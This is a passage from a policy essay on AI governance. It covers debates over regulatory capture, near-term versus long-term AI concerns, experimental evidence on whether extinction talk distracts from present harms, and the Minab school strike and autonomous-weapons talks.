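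His answer to the September essay was "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they can slow down whenever they like, without action from Washington. They also have a commercial reason to slow down, since they would be liable for the damage if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

That is a fair challenge to any company that says its work is dangerous and continues it. But the two companies are less free to stop than Sacks suggests. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and mid-November, and could overtake them if they stopped. Sacks also told the companies to stop asking for relief from antitrust law and to agree not to build superintelligence, but such an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law. Even Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*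 (2026), which supports Sacks, says that talks between the companies about how fast to move are an antitrust problem.

The same article makes a stronger argument that audits cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. An audit that costs $5 million a year, to take an invented figure, is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, so a small company with a harmless product pays little. The article adds that Anthropic's investors also fund many of the groups that demand regulation, and that those groups would probably supply the auditors.

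The FRONTIER Act deals with the first problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A shortage of auditors is the more likely bottleneck. amuseonx warns that if only three organisations qualified and each took nine months to start, a company just above the threshold could run out of money while it waited. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check every year whether there are enough auditors and whether they are independent. On liability, Amodei writes in his November essay that complying with a new law should not protect companies from being sued, so his position is unlikely to be an attempt to avoid lawsuits.

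Anthropic's motives matter less than which companies a rule would burden. A company can benefit from a rule that also makes everyone safer. Waiting periods and embedded evaluators would mainly burden the few companies at the frontier, including Anthropic, so they would do little to keep out start-ups. Requiring a licence to train any model would keep them out much more effectively. The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing when it concerns who writes the standards and picks the auditors, and much of it would no longer apply if the government chose and paid the auditors.

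The government could still misuse its power over AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. The Commerce Department gave grounds for this worry in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. A licensing agency could let an administration do more than it can under existing powers, although a law with a right of appeal might also restrain it.

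### Bad rules, partisanship and faster racing

Bad rules can last a long time. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carrier. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, but 40 years is longer than most forecasts allow for the whole transition to advanced AI. The EU's amendment suggests that AI rules may be easier to change, at least when companies want them weaker. Rules that hurt only future competitors are more likely to stay, because the companies that benefit will defend them and those that would gain from repeal may not exist yet. Expiry dates and regular reviews would make bad rules easier to remove.

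Advocacy can also turn safety into one party's cause. According to Kraus, some Republicans already treat "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. After the Democrats won Congress, Sacks predicted that they would use the approval of AI models to build a censorship state. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are flawed, so advocates have little to lose. But the FRONTIER Act and a House bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI products have sponsors from both parties, and the Senate talks also involve both. If advocates tied the cause to one party, they could lose the other's support, and with it the best chance of passing a law that Trump would sign.

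Finally, warnings can speed up the race they are meant to prevent. Amodei concedes that a safety-minded company that stays in the lead can set an example for others but also accelerates the field. The nuclear example shows the same problem. Szilard's early understanding of the bomb led him to ask physicists in 1939 to keep their results secret, but a French team published anyway. Later that year, afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, he helped write Albert Einstein's letter telling President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. The letter helped start the American programme. By the time it was clear that Germany had never come close to building a bomb, the United States had nearly finished its own.

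## Present-day AI policy and the long term

Warnings about advanced AI could also do harm by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords could not rule out a catastrophe, but it thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

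### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Near-term AI policy consists of rules for systems that are in use now or soon will be, such as rules on bias, privacy, jobs and weapons. For longtermists, a long-term concern is one about effects that would last for many generations. Near-term policy and long-term concerns can overlap, because a rule about today's systems might shape a society for centuries.

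Most people use "near-term" and "long-term" more loosely, as names for two opposing camps. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that this usage mixes up four things that are each a matter of degree: how capable the AI system is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. They also mention how long the effects last, which is not one of their four scales but matters most to longtermists.

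| | Biased hiring software | Surveillance that keeps a dictator in power | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Already in use | Already in use | Far beyond most current systems |
| When effects begin | Now | Now | Perhaps in a few years, perhaps much later |
| Certainty | Well documented | Surveillance is well documented, its permanence is a guess | Speculative |
| Extremity | Serious for the people it rejects | A whole country or more | Everyone |
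| How long effects last | Usually part of a career | Possibly for ever | Possibly for ever |

The first example is near-term on every scale, but the second is near-term on some and long-term on others. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that researchers have neglected such cases because neither camp regards them as its own.

The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. They and Etzioni really disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Since then, many people who worry about an AI takeover have come to expect AI capable of one within a few years, so "long-term" now poorly describes when they expect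 the danger.

### The charge of distraction

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, argues in detail against longtermist priorities in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp, who wrote the paper, accept that future people matter and that powerful AI carries long-term risks, but they object to how longtermists reason about those risks.

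Critics accuse longtermists of technological determinism, meaning that they treat AGI as inevitable. In the critics' view, a guess that AGI might arrive becomes a fixed assumption, and citizens debate how to align it without ever deciding whether they want it. The charge fits Dafoe's definition of AI governance fairly well, since that definition takes the transition to advanced AI as given. But it doesn't fit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

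Another charge is false precision. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe come from asking experts what they think, not from repeated trials as with a coin toss. Multiplying these guesses by trillions of future lives produces a figure that looks rigorous and outweighs everything else. Beyond the general objections to such calculations, Müller and Spielkamp suspect that longtermists favour dangers that are easy to model. A danger that is harder to model is that human rights violations could weaken democracy and then international cooperation, which could leave countries unable to stop a later catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but admit that showing a bias against it would take more research. If they are right, longtermists should care more about human rights today, so the argument also suggests that present-day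 and long-term concerns support each other.

They also say that longtermism looks politically neutral only because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. They argue that its calculations have no good way to include dignity or justice, and allow a large enough benefit to outweigh anybody's rights. This is a fair criticism of the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes, which gave no value to freedom. Including a value for freedom would not satisfy someone who thinks that rights limit what governments may do, whatever the benefits, but they could still have strong reasons to prevent a dictatorship or an AI takeover, since both would violate rights on an enormous scale.

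Müller and Spielkamp conclude that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other, but not while longtermists give extinction overwhelming weight, because no present harm could then take priority. This is a problem for strong longtermism, but much less of one for people who prioritise AI for the sake of those already alive, as Shulman and Thornley's argument allows.

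Later events have weakened the position paper's claim that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it costs them nothing. According to the paper, their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. But Anthropic has since delayed its next model, and investors would hardly have paid for Leading the Future's election campaign if safety laws cost them nothing.

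### The evidence on distraction

Talk of extinction distracts people from present harms only if it causes something that reduces attention to those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies this test to the claim that such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment. Investment did rise, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. More investment also would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

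The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, about 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

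The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, compared with the control group. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, repeated the main questions from the first two.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
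| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Only the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harm points towards distraction. It narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

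This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or job losses. We can infer little from it about the effect of years of such headlines, and even less about institutions, because a parliamentary committee has to divide its time between dangers, while a participant can rate both more highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

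Evidence from institutions is mixed on whether concern about long-term AI risk distracts from present harms. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias in 2025 and kept its work on dangerous capabilities, as critics would have predicted, but the political retreat from "AI safety" that year is at least as likely a cause. Segerie reports in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that child safety was the main AI risk at a recent G7 meeting, and that the ministers' declaration did not include loss of control. Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI than the European AI & Society Fund does, but that would be evidence of distraction only if Coefficient would otherwise have funded work on bias, and it usually compares AI with causes like pandemics and global health.

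Fear of an AI takeover does not seem to have crowded out much else in submissions to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations consultation. By Segerie's count, only one of the 1,534 submissions contained "takeover", while 518 contained "cyber". According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other kind of contributor. Many of these groups may have more urgent worries than a takeover. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya, and asks whose livelihoods people have in mind when they call extinction the most important risk.

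Counting words is a crude method, though. It misses people who describe a takeover in other terms, as Segerie accepted. It can also count people who mention a danger only to dismiss it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, for example, asks for "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat (Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*). And the count shows what contributors wanted to discuss, which may differ from what officials spend their time on.

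### How present harms could have lasting effects

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone cite, described two seemingly separate communities of researchers and called for a bridge between them. One reason to build it is that present harms might raise existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, trace several ways this could happen without any AGI. One runs through social media:

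1. Companies train recommendation systems to keep people on their sites for as long as possible.
2. The systems learn that anger and alarm hold people's attention, so they promote more of both, including false stories about vaccines.
3. People trust health authorities less, and divided politicians find it harder to agree on anything.
4. A pandemic much worse than COVID-19 arrives, and too few people accept vaccines or quarantine to contain it.

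Technology companies can also become strong enough to resist governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The other routes include surveillance by repressive governments and rivalry between states, which could divert money from work on other dangers.

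Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities, so it is hard to tell how much these routes matter. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that misinformation spread by recommendation systems accounted for a twentieth of Ord's 1 in 30 risk from engineered pandemics. That would be a risk of 1 in 600, higher than his whole estimate for nuclear war. Even then, a longtermist might reduce the risk more cheaply by paying for vaccines or laboratory safety. The argument is enough to show that longtermists should not ignore present harms, but not that they should put them first.

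Dafoe's account of how research influences decisions suggests that regulating present-day AI could also prepare governments for later risks. Officials who enforce rules on hiring software learn how to get evidence out of a company and defend a finding in court. They also gain the trust of ministers, who may later need advice on something more dangerous. Some of this experience will be less useful for later risks, because checking software for bias means comparing how it treats different groups, which is little help in finding out whether a model is hiding its goals.

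Public concern may carry over more easily. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigners can build support for regulation by starting with harms people already worry about, such as losing their jobs. One reader of Segerie's essay suggested telling people who worry about racist AI that companies can't reliably stop it from being racist even when they want to. This also introduces them to the alignment problem.

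### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

People who can't agree on which harms matter most may still want the same law. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that such people use what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which they agree on a practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement. This approach suits cases where the disagreement looks hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, since countries with very different philosophies and religions accepted the same list of rights.

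A civil rights lawyer and a longtermist could both support protection for whistleblowers at AI companies without agreeing on why. The lawyer might want engineers to be able to report a discriminatory product, while the longtermist might want them to be able to report an executive who is building secret loyalties into a model. Stix and Maas suggest several other areas for this kind of cooperation, including disinformation, surveillance, military AI and norms about publishing research that criminals could misuse.

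Stix and Maas argue that a divided field has less influence. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, Stix and Maas think, missed a chance to influence policy. These are only two cases, and the treaty also depended on what the American and Soviet governments wanted.

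Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. An agreement can break down as soon as a question comes up that the parties never settled. For example, if an auditor had money for only one inspection, the lawyer would want it to inspect a recruitment company and the longtermist would want it to inspect OpenAI. An early agreement can also end a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on words such as "responsible AI", which don't commit them to anything.

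Segerie gives an example of this last problem in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. To avoid putting officials off, they referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks without naming any, not even cyberattacks. Segerie's think tank refused to sign. More than 200 of the submissions to the UN dialogue also asked for red lines, but this apparently broad support may not last once someone has to decide where to draw them.

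### The strike on a school in Minab

Military AI is one of the areas where near-term and long-term concerns overlap most. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

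The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed a wall between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football field a year later. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a different system from the targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility (The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*).

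American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources. Maven helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff expected it to detect outdated information. The military had also cut the teams responsible for protecting civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school (Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*).

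Most of these details come from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished Pentagon investigation, so they may be incomplete. But if they are right, better software was only one of several ways to prevent the strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Sixty-three people working one eight-hour shift could have spent half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets, and the Pentagon could easily have afforded them. It had fewer people checking targets because of decisions about staffing and speed, not because the technology made checks impossible.

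Someone who cares mainly about civilians today would want more people to review the targets that software suggests, newer images of those targets, and a commander who is accountable for mistakes. A longtermist has reason to want the same things. If officers get used to approving whatever the software suggests, human control of force could become a formality long before any army is fully automated. A future ruler might then need very few people's consent to use force. Faster targeting could also make a nuclear crisis harder to control.

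### What the November agreement covers

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of experts has two years to draft the rules and recommend whether they should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

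The choice of the word "develop" is itself an incompletely theorised agreement, and it shows how little such an agreement can achieve. It let the talks continue but imposes no new restrictions. The main obstacle was that powerful states want to keep their options open, not a dispute between near-term and long-term campaigners, who have worked together on this issue for years. Even a perfectly united movement might not have changed those states' position.

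The rules might not have covered Maven anyway. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) explains that the central question is how much human judgement remains when a system identifies and attacks a target. At Minab, the software helped to prepare targets and people ordered the strike. A treaty that banned only weapons that attack without human approval would still allow this, even if the approval took only seconds. Campaigners who want to prevent another strike like Minab therefore need rules on software that advises people, as well as on weapons that act alone.

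The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would protect civilians in war and might make AI-enabled coups harder, since robots that could not lawfully target people would be less useful to a would-be dictator. But a treaty about war might not stop a government from using similar machines for policing.

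### When the recommendations differ

The two concerns could lead to different policies if autonomous weapons became more careful than soldiers. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven tools that recheck the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and these tools have reportedly found some anomalies. Almost everyone could support software that can cancel a strike but never order one, as long as officers don't do less checking themselves because of it.

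A fully automated system would be harder to agree on. In a hypothetical case, it would save 1,000 civilians a year by making fewer mistakes than people do, but would raise the yearly chance of a war that kills 5 billion people by 1 in 10 million. The added risk is 500 expected deaths a year. Someone who wanted to save as many people alive today as possible would deploy the system, and might think it wrong to leave the decision to less accurate soldiers. A longtermist would probably want a ban, because they would also count the chance that the war permanently ruined humanity's future, or that a ruler with an army that never refuses orders stayed in power for good.

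Some people who care mainly about present harms would join the longtermist in wanting a ban, because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Those who only count lives would want a ban if the added risk were above 1 in 5 million a year, because the system would then take more lives than it saved even among people alive today. Below that level they would disagree with the longtermist, but nobody can measure a risk that small.
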